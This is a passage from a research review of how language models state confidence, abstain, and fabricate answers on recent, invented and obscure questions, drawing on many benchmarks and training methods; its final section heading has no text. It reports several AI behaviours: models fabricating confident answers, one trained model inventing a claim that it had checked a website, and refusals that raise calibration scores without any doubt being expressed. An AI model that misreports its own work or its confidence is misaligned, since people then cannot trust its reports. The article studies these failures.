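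The ConfabQA benchmark, from Kazei's *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), has 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema, including 488 about events after the cutoff. Of those 488, Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, answered 95 correctly and 246 incorrectly, and declined to answer 147. It declined none of the 296 questions about earlier events, although it got 156 of them wrong.

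The refusals were therefore triggered by recency, or something that accompanied it, rather than by ignorance in general. Nearly every later question named a year, which may have been enough to trigger a refusal. When Kazei altered the model's activations to suppress refusals, most turned into wrong answers. So unlike many of GPT-5's denials, these refusals were mostly on questions the model couldn't have answered correctly.

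Qwen3-1.7B got 95 of the 488 later questions right (19.5%), a far higher share than in EHQ-3000, where 4.8% of replies about later events were correct and unhedged. Some of the 95 may be lucky guesses or predictions. Others may be about events the model saw in training, since its cutoff is uncertain. Qian and colleagues list no reported cutoff for the related Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-1.7B graded its own answers, and a Google model with web search graded them more strictly. Nobody had checked the answer key for 400 of the 488 questions.

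Kazei measured token probability but didn't ask for stated confidence. Across all 784 questions, the average probability per token was about 90% for correct answers and 86% for incorrect ones, and the two ranges overlapped heavily. The five most confident fabrications averaged about 95%. Refusals also had high token probabilities, because a fluent statement of ignorance is as predictable as a fluent answer. A threshold on token probability would therefore have been a poor way to find the 95 correct answers.

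### Calibration before and after the cutoff

Confidence stated as a percentage can be compared with accuracy more directly than claims or refusals can. For *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), Wu, Lu and colleagues built questions from 4,760 scientific advances that appeared between January 2024 and March 2026. A yes/no question might ask whether a method would reach a certain result by a given month. Altered versions raised the target or added a condition that the advance didn't meet, so the right answer was "no". Multiple-choice questions asked which of four approaches would solve a problem. The models also reported their confidence.

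Wu and colleagues took a random sample of 500 advances and compared three models' results on those from before and after each model's cutoff. The table shows the results without web search. Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy, so a negative value means the model was underconfident.

| Question and model | ECE before | ECE after | Overconfidence before | Overconfidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
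| Multiple choice, GPT-5.4 | 0.040 | 0.041 | 0.003 | −0.005 |
| Multiple choice, DeepSeek R1 | 0.252 | 0.332 | 0.246 | 0.332 |
| Multiple choice, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.074 | 0.040 | −0.051 | −0.008 |
| Yes/no, GPT-5.4 | 0.109 | 0.152 | 0.067 | 0.071 |
| Yes/no, DeepSeek R1 | 0.215 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.045 |
| Yes/no, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.401 | 0.448 | 0.401 | 0.448 |
| Altered yes/no, GPT-5.4 | 0.338 | 0.211 | 0.338 | 0.211 |
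| Altered yes/no, DeepSeek R1 | 0.497 | 0.564 | −0.039 | 0.141 |
| Altered yes/no, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.187 | 0.193 | 0.053 | −0.119 |

Calibration did not change consistently at the cutoff. ECE rose in seven of the nine comparisons and fell in two, and the average change was only +0.01. Overconfidence rose in five and fell in four, and the average change was −0.01. Some groups were fairly small, with 123 advances after the cutoff for GPT-5.4 and 119 before it for DeepSeek R1, so many of the individual changes could be noise.

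Accuracy hardly changed at the cutoff either, so the small change in confidence doesn't show that the models' confidence was insensitive to the cutoff. Over the whole set of questions, multiple-choice accuracy was only 3 to 6 percentage points lower after the cutoff for the four models with advances on both sides of it. Yes/no accuracy was close to 50% both before and after. Wu and colleagues had removed new method names and other identifying terms, so the models may have failed to connect a question with a paper in their training data. If they mostly weren't recalling the earlier advances, there was little reason to expect their confidence to fall on the later ones.

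The separate yes/no rows are hard to interpret because the right answer is always "yes" for the original questions and always "no" for the altered ones. A model that answers "yes" to everything with 90% confidence would have an ECE of 0.10 on the original questions and 0.90 on the altered ones. Llama 3.3 came close to answering "yes" to everything, with 93% accuracy on the original questions and 9% on the altered ones.

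When Wu and colleagues combined the two versions, all six models were overconfident. Their average confidence ranged from 56% to 76%, and their accuracy from 45% to 52%. The outcomes were at least partly predictable, since people who saw the same background evidence as GPT-4o correctly answered 73% of a sample of yes/no questions about AI, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o. However, these people answered after many of the events had happened, and they may have recognised some despite instructions to skip those.

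Multiple-choice results varied much more between models. Every advance in the set came after the cutoffs of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. GPT-4o was 88% confident on average and right 53% of the time, while Llama was 82% confident and right 43% of the time. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, average confidence was within one percentage point of accuracy on advances after their cutoffs. But the same two models were about 20 percentage points too confident across all the yes/no questions, so a model can be well calibrated on one kind of question about the future and poorly calibrated on another.

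### Forecasts of market and research outcomes

Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, supply questions with clear outcomes and dates. *Introducing FORECAST* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025), an early test of this general kind, took questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and compared small models' confidence, derived from token probabilities, with the forecasts of the site's users. More recent tests ask models to state a probability and compare it with the outcome.

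*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) asked five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, how confident they were that the answer to each market question was "yes", from 0 to 100%, so 5% means strong confidence in "no". The prompt told the models to be calibrated. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) reports that the models in that test were overconfident on 300 questions from the Kalshi market, and that most did worse than always forecasting the overall rate of "yes" outcomes.

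Li and colleagues found somewhat better results with 3,000 questions from another market, Polymarket. They gave six models only the question, with no search, and asked for a probability. On markets that closed from the end of June 2025 onwards, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with about 0.216 for a constant forecast. Qwen2.5 32B did about as well as the constant forecast, and Qwen2.5 7B did worse.

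The label "post-cutoff" doesn't fit all of these models. Li and colleagues set the dividing line by the earliest Claude cutoff, but they list a January 2026 cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so its training data may include some of the later outcomes. Claude Opus 4.1, with an estimated cutoff of March 2025, provides the cleanest test among the Claude models. Its Brier score of 0.183 was the best of the six and about 15% lower than the constant forecast's.

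The models also did no better on events they could have seen. Opus 4.1 scored 0.211 on markets that closed before 2025, worse than on later ones. The two periods contain different questions, so this doesn't mean that the model predicts better than it remembers. But it suggests that an event's date is a poor guide to whether a model can recall the outcome of a narrow market question.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) compared a model's stated chances of resolving mathematical conjectures that were still open when its training ended with its actual results. The stated chances averaged 62% across 87 problems, which implied about 54 solutions, but the model solved nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by reporting 50% every time.

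The ratings still ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. But with only nine successes, ratings unrelated to the outcome would have an AUROC between about 0.3 and 0.7 in 95% of such tests, so this is modest evidence that the ranking is useful.

Rescaling can improve a model's poor probabilities if it generally gives higher probabilities to the events that happen. On Fezzi's 675 older cancer trials, with patient numbers included, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered 0 or 100 for 85% of them. Its Brier score was 0.223, worse than the 0.185 from forecasting the actual completion rate for every trial. Fezzi fitted a correction on each half of the trials and applied it to the other half, which lowered the score to 0.148. But the models may have memorized many of these outcomes. A correction fitted to memorized outcomes would probably leave forecasts for new trials too confident,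 because models rank trials less accurately when they have no memorized outcomes to draw on.

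## Confidence on invented, obscure and withheld facts

A question about a recent event often names a year, which can indicate that the model's training data may not cover the answer. A question about an imaginary animal or a little-known record usually contains no such clue. The model can then use only the subject's apparent familiarity to judge whether it can answer, and it may recognise the subject without having the requested fact.

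### Early ratings of unanswerable questions

Liu, Wang and colleagues tested how the models of the time handled questions outside their training data in *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (2023). Their benchmark, UnknownBench, has about 6,600 unanswerable questions and about 6,700 similar ones that have answers. Some of the unanswerable questions ask about made-up things, such as the capital of Eprurg. Others replace a noun in a real search query with an invented word, or assume something false, such as that human blood is colourless.

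GPT-4 refused 65% of the unanswerable questions and 12% of the answerable ones, while Claude 2 refused 43% and 8%. The smallest Llama 2, before chat training, refused about 7% of each, so its refusals did not indicate whether a question had an answer. Models that didn't refuse often made something up. For example, ChatGPT identified an invented animal, the Arachuito, as the Brazilian wandering spider and gave it a lifespan of one to two years.

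In a separate prompt, the researchers asked the models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 without answering the question, and to give a lower rating if the question seemed unanswerable. A low rating for the question about Eprurg therefore shows that a model can spot a dubious question when told to look for one, but not that it would doubt an answer it had already made up. The commercial models generally rated the unanswerable questions lower, while the open models were less consistent.

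Claude 2's accuracy on the answerable questions rose with its stated confidence. Liu and colleagues also report that it was right 13% of the time at a rating of 3, 32% at 7, 42% at 8 and 52% at 9. But 89% of the ratings were 7 or 8, and the counts imply an AUROC of only about 0.59. The researchers describe Claude 2 as relatively well calibrated, which seems generous given that its average rating was 7.4 out of 10 and only 38% of its answers were right.

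The tone of the answers was no better at predicting whether they were right. GPT-4 rated how confident 1,014 of Claude 2's answers sounded. It put 868 in the top category, but only 42% of those were right.

### Calibration in EHQ-3000

EHQ-3000 covers later events as well as invented, obscure and withheld facts. Şenol and colleagues ran the test in August 2026 with search and tools off, and rejected any reply for which the provider reported hidden reasoning. After replying, each model gave its confidence from 0 to 100 in a second turn.

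The table covers only replies that the researchers' software labelled as unqualified answers. The researchers publish calibration as 1 minus ECE, which is converted here to ECE. The share of correct answers is calculated from their other scores.

| Model | Questions it answered without qualification | Of those answers, correct | ECE of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 26% | 39% | 0.14 |
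| GPT-5.4-mini | 72% | 12% | 0.37 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 57% | 15% | 0.39 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 18% | 29% | 0.40 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 14% | 20% | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 20% | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 64% | 12% | 0.46 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 14% | 21% | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 43% | 24% | 0.55 |
| Nova Pro | 56% | 13% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 14% | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o mini | 73% | 10% | 0.70 |
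| Nova Micro | 56% | 6% | 0.72 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 43% | 9% | 0.74 |

Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so these figures limit how confident the models could have been on average. GPT-5.4-mini was right in 12% of its answers, so its average confidence was at most 49%, which is far too high but would still give a user some warning. Gemma 4 31B was right in only 9%. With so few right answers, an ECE of 0.74 means that its average confidence was between about 66% and 83%.

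On the invented and withheld items, which make up half of the test, every unqualified answer is wrong, so ECE equals the average confidence and AUROC is undefined. Some answers to the other half are right, but ECE doesn't show whether they got higher confidence than the wrong ones.

How often a model declined or hedged did not reliably predict its calibration. Claude 4.5 Haiku did so most often, yet its ECE was slightly worse than that of GPT-5.4-mini, which answered nearly three quarters of the questions. Across the 14 models, the correlation between this restraint and the calibration score was 0.33, with a 95% interval from −0.20 to 0.67. With so few models, the result is compatible with no relation or a fairly strong one.

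Each model's ECE also covered only the questions it chose to answer. Claude 5 Sonnet's ECE may be low partly because it chose those questions well, since 39% of its answers were right. Giving the four kinds of question equal weight in the calibration score moved Claude 5 Sonnet from first to fourth in the overall ranking, which combines restraint, avoidance of false answers and calibration. But some groups in that reanalysis contained very few answers, so the new ranking isn't necessarily more accurate.

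To test whether the models were just being cautious on the withheld-information questions, Şenol and colleagues restored the missing value in 259 documents and asked the same questions again. The models abstained or hedged on 96.6% of the versions with the value missing and answered 99.2% correctly when it was restored, so they were responding to the missing value. The other three kinds of question had no such control, so a model that declined to discuss an invented institute might have declined to discuss a real one too.

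The automatic labels, whose agreement with human labels was only 0.41, also affect the calibration scores. Of the replies that people classed as abstentions or hedges, the software classed 23% as unqualified answers. If a model correctly says with 98% confidence that an institute doesn't exist, and the software mislabels this as an answer, ECE counts it as a falsehood stated with that confidence. When the researchers recalculated the overall scores with human labels for a sample of 560 replies, the four Claude models kept the top four places, though in a different order.

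The test did not allow hidden reasoning, which excluded some newer models. Podolak and Verma found that reasoning can improve stated confidence, so the table's results may not apply well to models that reason before they reply.

### A confidence figure after "I don't know"

If a model declines to name the director of an invented institute and then reports 98% confidence, that figure may apply to the decision to decline or to the claim that the institute does not exist.

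Şenol and colleagues tried to prevent this ambiguity by telling the models to report 0 if they had given no factual answer. The share of abstentions followed by exactly 0 ranged from 6.9% to 79.6%, with a median of 35.6%. When the models didn't comply, eleven mostly reported 1, as if the scale, converted to run from 0 to 1, had only two values, while Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude 5 Sonnet mostly reported values such as 0.95 or 0.98. The researchers think values like 0.95 and 0.98 plausibly express confidence in the decision to abstain.

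Including the confidence a model states after abstaining can change its apparent calibration a great deal. An earlier version of the score included these figures, and leaving them out raised Nova Micro's ECE from 0.49 to 0.72 and lowered Claude 5 Sonnet's from 0.29 to 0.14. If a model reports 0 after each abstention, the score gains many perfectly calibrated replies, which can hide overconfidence in the answers the model does give. Reporting 98% after a sensible refusal makes a model look badly overconfident.

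Making the model answer first reduces the ambiguity. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), the model gives a "belief answer" and then, in a second turn, the probability that it is correct. To separate the model's confidence from its decision to abstain, the researchers also show it its own answer, tell it that the answer has, for example, a 95% chance of being right, and ask whether to give it or abstain. If the model still abstains, doubt about the answer is unlikely to be the reason.

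A model can correctly deny knowing about something and then make false claims in the same reply. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) read 64 replies in which models had abstained from questions about invented things, and found false information in 11 of them. Qwen 3 8B, for example, correctly said that it knew of no well-documented "Delta Air train crash", but then made up a train derailment that had briefly grounded a plane in 2017. A single confidence figure could not describe both the correct denial and the false claim.

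How a study scores "I don't know" also affects how well methods for detecting false answers appear to work. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, retested 14 published methods for detecting or reducing such answers. The detection methods flagged confident errors less readily than replies that voiced uncertainty. If a study counts both as errors, a method can score well by flagging replies in which the model has already admitted doubt, even though users need more help with the confident errors.

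### From invented names to obscure facts

Jung and Gonen built PhantomBench by recombining parts of real names into more than 62,000 new ones, such as "Battle for Wagner". They kept only names with no match in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. A later web search suggested that 4.6% of a sample of these names did exist, but removing those didn't change the findings. They measured how often 23 models failed to abstain, but didn't ask the models how confident they were.

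Gemini 3.6 Flash failed to abstain 6% of the time when asked directly whether an invented term existed, but 42% of the time when asked what the term meant, a question that presupposes the term exists. The invented names also consist of familiar parts, which may suppress a refusal much as familiar names did in Claude, but Jung and Gonen didn't examine the models' internal activity.

The models responded to invented names much as they did to rare real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, prompt and question set, the abstention rate for invented names correlated at 0.78 with the rate for rare names and 0.31 with the rate for common names. Jung and Gonen propose using invented names in place of rare ones, which are harder to find and check. Invented names may work for testing whether a model abstains, but not for testing whether its confidence predicts which answers are right.

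Obscure facts do allow that test, and the results vary by model. Tao and colleagues found that on SimpleQA, stated confidence helped predict whether an answer was right for GPT-5 but not for Claude Sonnet 4.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, tested 15 models on 200 private four-option questions, running each question three times. Fifty questions ask for a particular word in a well-known text, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book. Another fifty ask for details that the researchers thought no one could know without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The rest test mathematics and spatial reasoning.

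On the unknowable questions, the models' stated confidence was mostly about 25%, the chance of guessing one of four options correctly. The prompt gave 25 as the figure for a random guess, which may have influenced their answers. Several of the stronger models were right much more often than that, presumably because some options were more plausible than others. The models' confidence fell appropriately on these questions, but a figure that stays at 25% can't show which guesses were right.

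The word questions were harder to judge. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the worst-calibrated model in the test, was badly overconfident on them but slightly underconfident about unknowable details. Nearly all of its ratings were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%. Its confidence was apparently lower when a detail was unknowable, such as the colour of a kiosk, but not when it had failed to memorise a fact, such as the position of a word in a famous book. Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident on all four kinds of question, and it was more often right when it reported higher confidence.

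Some models refused the word questions, mostly on copyright grounds. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored each refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence. Such a guess is perfectly calibrated on average, so a model could improve its calibration score by refusing to quote a book, without expressing any doubt about the answer.

A wrong answer to an obscure question doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact. Kim and colleagues suggest rewording the question about ten times without adding hints, and counting the knowledge as accessible if any version gets the right answer. In their own tests, which used 30 rewordings, the median success rate for questions in this class was 17% for a Gemma model and 13% for a Llama model.

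Luck could produce some of those successes. A model that guesses among common football scores would probably guess the right one at least once in 30 attempts, even if it had no record of the match. The test is more convincing for questions with thousands of possible answers, such as a person's name. The test also helps interpret stated confidence. If the model retrieves a fact for only one of six wordings, 90% confidence is too high even though the fact is stored in its parameters.

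### A reported inversion, and a possible explanation

Mason (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, reports results for four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, from the OLMo, Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The AUROC of their stated confidence was between 0.28 and 0.36, below the 0.5 expected if confidence were uninformative. Taken at face value, these results suggest that users should put more trust in the answers these models are less confident in.

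The questions ranged from common facts to plausible inventions, such as a syndrome with a made-up name, and Mason found that confidence was highest on the plausible inventions. This doesn't by itself show that the confident replies were wrong, because a model could correctly answer "There is no such syndrome" and report 95% confidence.

Mason doesn't explain how ratings attached to refusals and denials were counted in the AUROC. Elsewhere in the paper, AUROC measures how well a signal separates answerable from unanswerable questions, not right from wrong replies. If Mason scored confidence the same way, every confident denial would have lowered the result.

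To see how large the effect could be, suppose a model answers 100 answerable questions correctly, with 80% confidence in each answer. It is also asked 100 questions about invented subjects. For 68 of these, it correctly says that the subject doesn't exist, with 95% confidence. For the other 32, it makes up an answer, with 60% confidence. Every false reply then has lower confidence than every true one.

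| Treatment of the 68 denials | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ignore the replies and compare answerable with unanswerable questions | 0.32 |
| Count the denials as wrong | 0.32 |
| Leave the denials out | 1.00 |
| Count the denials as right | 1.00 |

A perfect ranking can therefore produce a figure in the middle of Mason's range. In this example, the lower AUROC equals the share of unanswerable questions for which the model made something up. To match the reported range, the model would have to give correct, confident denials on 64% to 72% of those questions.

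The models may well have declined or denied that often. Half of the 200 questions in Mason's main set are unanswerable, and abstaining on those counts as right. The models' replies were right 75.8% of the time, so even if they got every answerable question right, they must have abstained on, or denied, at least 52% of the unanswerable ones. If they got 84% of the answerable questions right, that share would be 68%, as in the example. However, Mason doesn't say whether the self-report figures come from this set.

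The explanation is harder to sustain because Mason also observed that the models were less confident about private matters and future events, which make up a quarter of the unanswerable questions in the main set. If the models rated their confidence lower on those questions than on known facts, they would have to give confident denials on 85% to 96% of the remaining questions to produce the reported range.

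Jung and Gonen's results suggest that only some small models could come close to this. When they asked for the meaning of an invented term, Qwen 3 4B failed to abstain 9% of the time, Llama 3.1 8B 26% and Mistral 7B 55%. Confident denials could plausibly account for most of an inversion in Qwen. An inversion in Mistral would also require at least some fabricated answers to have higher confidence than the right answers to ordinary questions. The two sets of questions differ, so this comparison is only a rough check.

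Other evidence gives little support for the idea that models are generally more confident when they are wrong. On average, stated confidence was higher for right answers than for wrong ones in the small open models that Kim and Kang tested, and in the newer models that Meyer and colleagues tested on trivia. Those tests used real questions with known answers, so they don't rule out a reversal that appears only when some questions are about invented subjects.

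*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) contains an even lower figure, an AUROC of 0.161 for Llama 3.1 8B on TruthfulQA. The same model and method scored 0.564 on TriviaQA. But the TruthfulQA result probably depends on a handful of wrong answers. The error rate, averaged over all possible confidence thresholds, was only 0.5%, so the grading must have accepted nearly every answer. Lenient grading may explain this surprisingly low error rate for a small model on questions chosen to mislead models.

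One could test Mason's finding directly by mixing real and invented syndromes and asking the model, "Does this syndrome exist? Answer yes or no, and give the chance that your answer is right." A denial would then be scored like any other answer, as right for the invented syndromes and wrong for the real ones. If AUROC were still near 0.3, confident denials couldn't explain it.

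## Whether training a model to report confidence carries over to unfamiliar questions

A developer can train a model to report its confidence accurately on questions with known answers, hoping that it will do the same on other questions. Those questions may be unfamiliar because they differ from the ones used in the confidence training, or because they ask for facts the model lacks. A question about a football final played after the training cutoff will often be unfamiliar in both ways, but most experiments have mainly tested the first kind.

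### Why ordinary training rewards guessing

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing an answer correctly. Under the usual scoring, a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, so a guess earns 0.2 points on average and abstaining earns 0. If each wrong answer loses *k* points, a guess earns 0.2 − 0.8*k* on average, so abstaining is better only if *k* is above 0.25.

A penalty of *t* / (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer makes it worth answering only when the chance of being right is above *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the threshold in their instructions. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know".

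Developers often use the same grading in reinforcement learning, where a model generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. This grading encourages guessing. It also doesn't train the model to report its confidence accurately, because "2-1, 10%" and "2-1, 95%" get the same reward.

Stating a penalty for wrong answers in the prompt can help even without retraining. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models they would gain 1 point for a right answer, lose 1 for a wrong one and gain 0.4 for "I don't know". The prompt also asked for a confidence figure and listed principles such as telling the truth. On PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure facts, GPT-5 mini answered 56% instead of 97%, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 36%.

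Under those payoffs, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 70%, but only about 64% of GPT-5 mini's answers were right. It earned about 0.34 points per question, less than the 0.4 it would have earned by never answering. The prompt made the model more cautious, but it still answered too often.

### Confidence labels from measured accuracy

To train a model on examples of good confidence ratings, a researcher must decide the right rating for each answer. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) based the ratings on the model's accuracy on similar questions. They divided arithmetic problems into narrow types, for instance by number of digits, and had GPT-3 answer 100 questions of each type. They labelled every answer with GPT-3's accuracy on that type, then trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 examples to write the label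 after the answer. The labels ignored differences within a type, so "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low label because GPT-3 usually failed at multiplying two-digit numbers.

Training GPT-3 to state its confidence on addition and subtraction problems helped on only one of two other sets of problems. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime below 208, the trained model's stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220 (lower is better), compared with 0.341 for giving every answer the same confidence, chosen to fit the training questions. On multiplication and division, the trained model scored 0.155 and the same constant confidence scored 0.153. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to its answer, which needed no extra training, did better than both, at 0.104.

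Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained a model to predict P(IK), its chance of answering a question correctly, from the question alone. They measured the model's accuracy on each trivia question by sampling 30 answers. If 20 answers were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". The prediction was read from an output added to the model, not written by the model as text. They also considered training the model to write a percentage, but early experiments showed no major gains.

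The table shows results for their largest model, which has 52 billion parameters. They trained one version of the predictor only on trivia, and the other on trivia, arithmetic, Python programming and Lambada (a test of predicting the last word of a passage). They didn't train either version on the school maths problems.

| Test | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia only | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
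|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| School maths | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The predictor's ability to rank questions carried over better than its calibration. After training on trivia alone, it was very good at separating the arithmetic problems that the model could solve from those it couldn't, but its probabilities were miscalibrated. On Lambada it gave low probabilities to almost every item, and its Brier score was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always reporting 50%. Training on four tasks improved the results on school maths too, although the predictor went from mostly underconfident to overconfident there.

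A model can get good at predicting whether it will answer correctly just by learning which questions are hard in general. To test whether models also learn about their own abilities, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability that had different training data. Each predicted its own success somewhat better than it predicted the other's, so each had learned at least a little about its own abilities.

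### A failed plan and an unplanned success

The labels can also come from how often the model's answers to the same question agree. The researcher samples several answers to each question, converts the level of agreement into a percentage, and trains the model to state that percentage in a single reply. Cacioli tried a variant with Gemma 3 4B, which had stated confidence at or near the maximum in almost every reply. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions but based the labels on how many were right, not how many agreed. Ten right answers gave a label of 95% and none gave 5%, so a wrong answer that the model repeated all ten times was labelled 5%.

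Cacioli registered the experiment in advance, including a rule for when to stop. He planned to train only on questions where the model's most common answer was right, to avoid teaching it false answers. This removed 893 of the 2,000 questions, including nearly all those with low confidence labels. On 1,000 new trivia questions, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the registered rule, the project should have stopped after this result.

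Cacioli concluded that the model had seen too few examples of low confidence and, departing from the plan, trained it again on all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774, compared with 0.501 for a control model trained with the same labels in random order. The trained model almost always reported either 5% or 95% confidence. It was right 22% of the time when it reported 5% and 77% of the time when it reported 95%, so its expected calibration error (ECE) was about 0.18. Accuracy was 49.7%, almost the same as in the planned experiment, so training on false answers probably wasn't the main reason for the drop.

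The improvement carried over only partly to the multiple-choice questions in MMLU, which were not in the training data. AUROC on these questions rose from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy also rose, from 54% to 77%, but the trained model wrote its answers in a different format, which may account for some of the gain. The control is of little use for comparison because Cacioli's software could read only 66 of its 498 replies. Cacioli describes the unplanned result as exploratory and in need of replication.

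### A reward for accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning can reward accurate confidence directly, without a label for each question. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model reason, answer, analyse its uncertainty and state a confidence *q*. If *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

R = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

The second term is the Brier penalty, which averages (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*) if the answer has a chance *p* of being right. The average reward is therefore:

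E[R] = *p* − (*q* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The model's average reward is highest when its stated confidence, *q*, equals its true chance of being right, *p*. The average reward is then *p*², which is larger for answers more likely to be right. Suppose a match has a 12% chance of ending 1-0 and an 8% chance of ending 2-1. Answering 1-0 with 12% confidence gives an average reward of 0.0144, while answering 2-1 with 8% confidence gives 0.0064. Answering 1-0 with 90% confidence gives −0.594.

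Both parts of the reward, correctness and calibration, matter. When Damani and colleagues rewarded only calibration, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero. A logarithmic calibration penalty can have the same effect even when each right answer earns a point. Under that reward, an answer with a 20% chance of being right, given with 20% confidence, earns −0.30 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. A model trained with this reward almost always gave an invalid answer in a simple prediction game, though the same reward did not cause this collapse on real questions.

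In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each supplied with eight paragraphs. Each answer depended on two of those paragraphs, and the researchers removed one of the two from a third of the questions and both from another third. On new questions of this kind, the model had an AUROC of 0.80 and an ECE of 0.08, compared with 0.50 and 0.54 for the same model trained with a right-or-wrong reward. The method therefore worked well on questions with missing information when the model had been trained on similar ones.

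The next table compares the two rewards on the original HotpotQA questions, with both paragraphs present, and on six tests unrelated to the training.

| Test | Accuracy with Brier-type reward | AUROC, right-or-wrong reward | AUROC, Brier-type reward | ECE, right-or-wrong reward | ECE, Brier-type reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 62% | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| TriviaQA | 61% | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
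| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91% | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42% | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| MATH-500 | 45% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 86% | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

AUROC improved on all six unrelated tests, but the model's overall level of confidence did not adapt well to their difficulty. If the model was overconfident throughout SimpleQA and underconfident throughout CommonsenseQA, the ECE figures suggest that its average confidence was about 46% and 61% respectively. That is a difference of 15 points, while accuracy differed by 79. Perhaps the model kept its confidence near the level that had suited the training questions. Its Brier score on SimpleQA was 0.24, while reporting 12% confidence on every question would have scored about 0.11 (lower is better).

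On one SimpleQA question, about who won an oceanography award in 2018, the model trained with the Brier-type reward gave a wrong name with 25% confidence. The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward gave a different wrong name with 100% confidence. The lower figure is a useful warning, but the first model partly invented the reasoning behind it. It wrote that the awarding society's website did not list the winner, but it had not checked the site.

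The choice of training questions also matters. The model trained on maths problems with the Brier-type reward had an AUROC of 0.52 on SimpleQA, barely better than chance, and an ECE of 0.54. Training it to report confidence in its calculations apparently did little to improve its confidence estimates when it had to recall obscure facts.

Damani and colleagues found similar average gains on unrelated tests with OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-8B. On HotpotQA itself, the Brier-type reward helped Qwen3-8B less than it had helped Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen3-8B's ECE was 0.23 with the Brier-type reward and 0.36 with the right-or-wrong reward. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) builds on the Brier-type reward to train models to reason about a distribution of answers.

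### Rewards for saying "I don't know"

Other researchers reward abstention instead of accurate confidence figures. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives full reward for a right answer or an expression of uncertainty, and none for a wrong answer. After this training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55% of PopQA questions, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22% to 40%. Right answers fell only from about 22% to 18% of all questions, so most abstentions replaced errors. However, a model that always abstained would also earn full reward, so something else in the training must have kept Qwen3-8B from doing so.

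A smaller reward for abstaining favors answering when the model's confidence is fairly high. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

Learning when to abstain doesn't necessarily teach a model to give accurate confidence figures. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining, then required it to answer every question in the six unrelated tests and state its confidence. Its average AUROC was 0.59 and its ECE was 0.35, compared with 0.68 and 0.21 for the model trained with the Brier-type reward. They point out that the abstention reward only teaches a model to judge whether its chance of being right is above one threshold.

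### Accuracy near the training questions, consistency elsewhere

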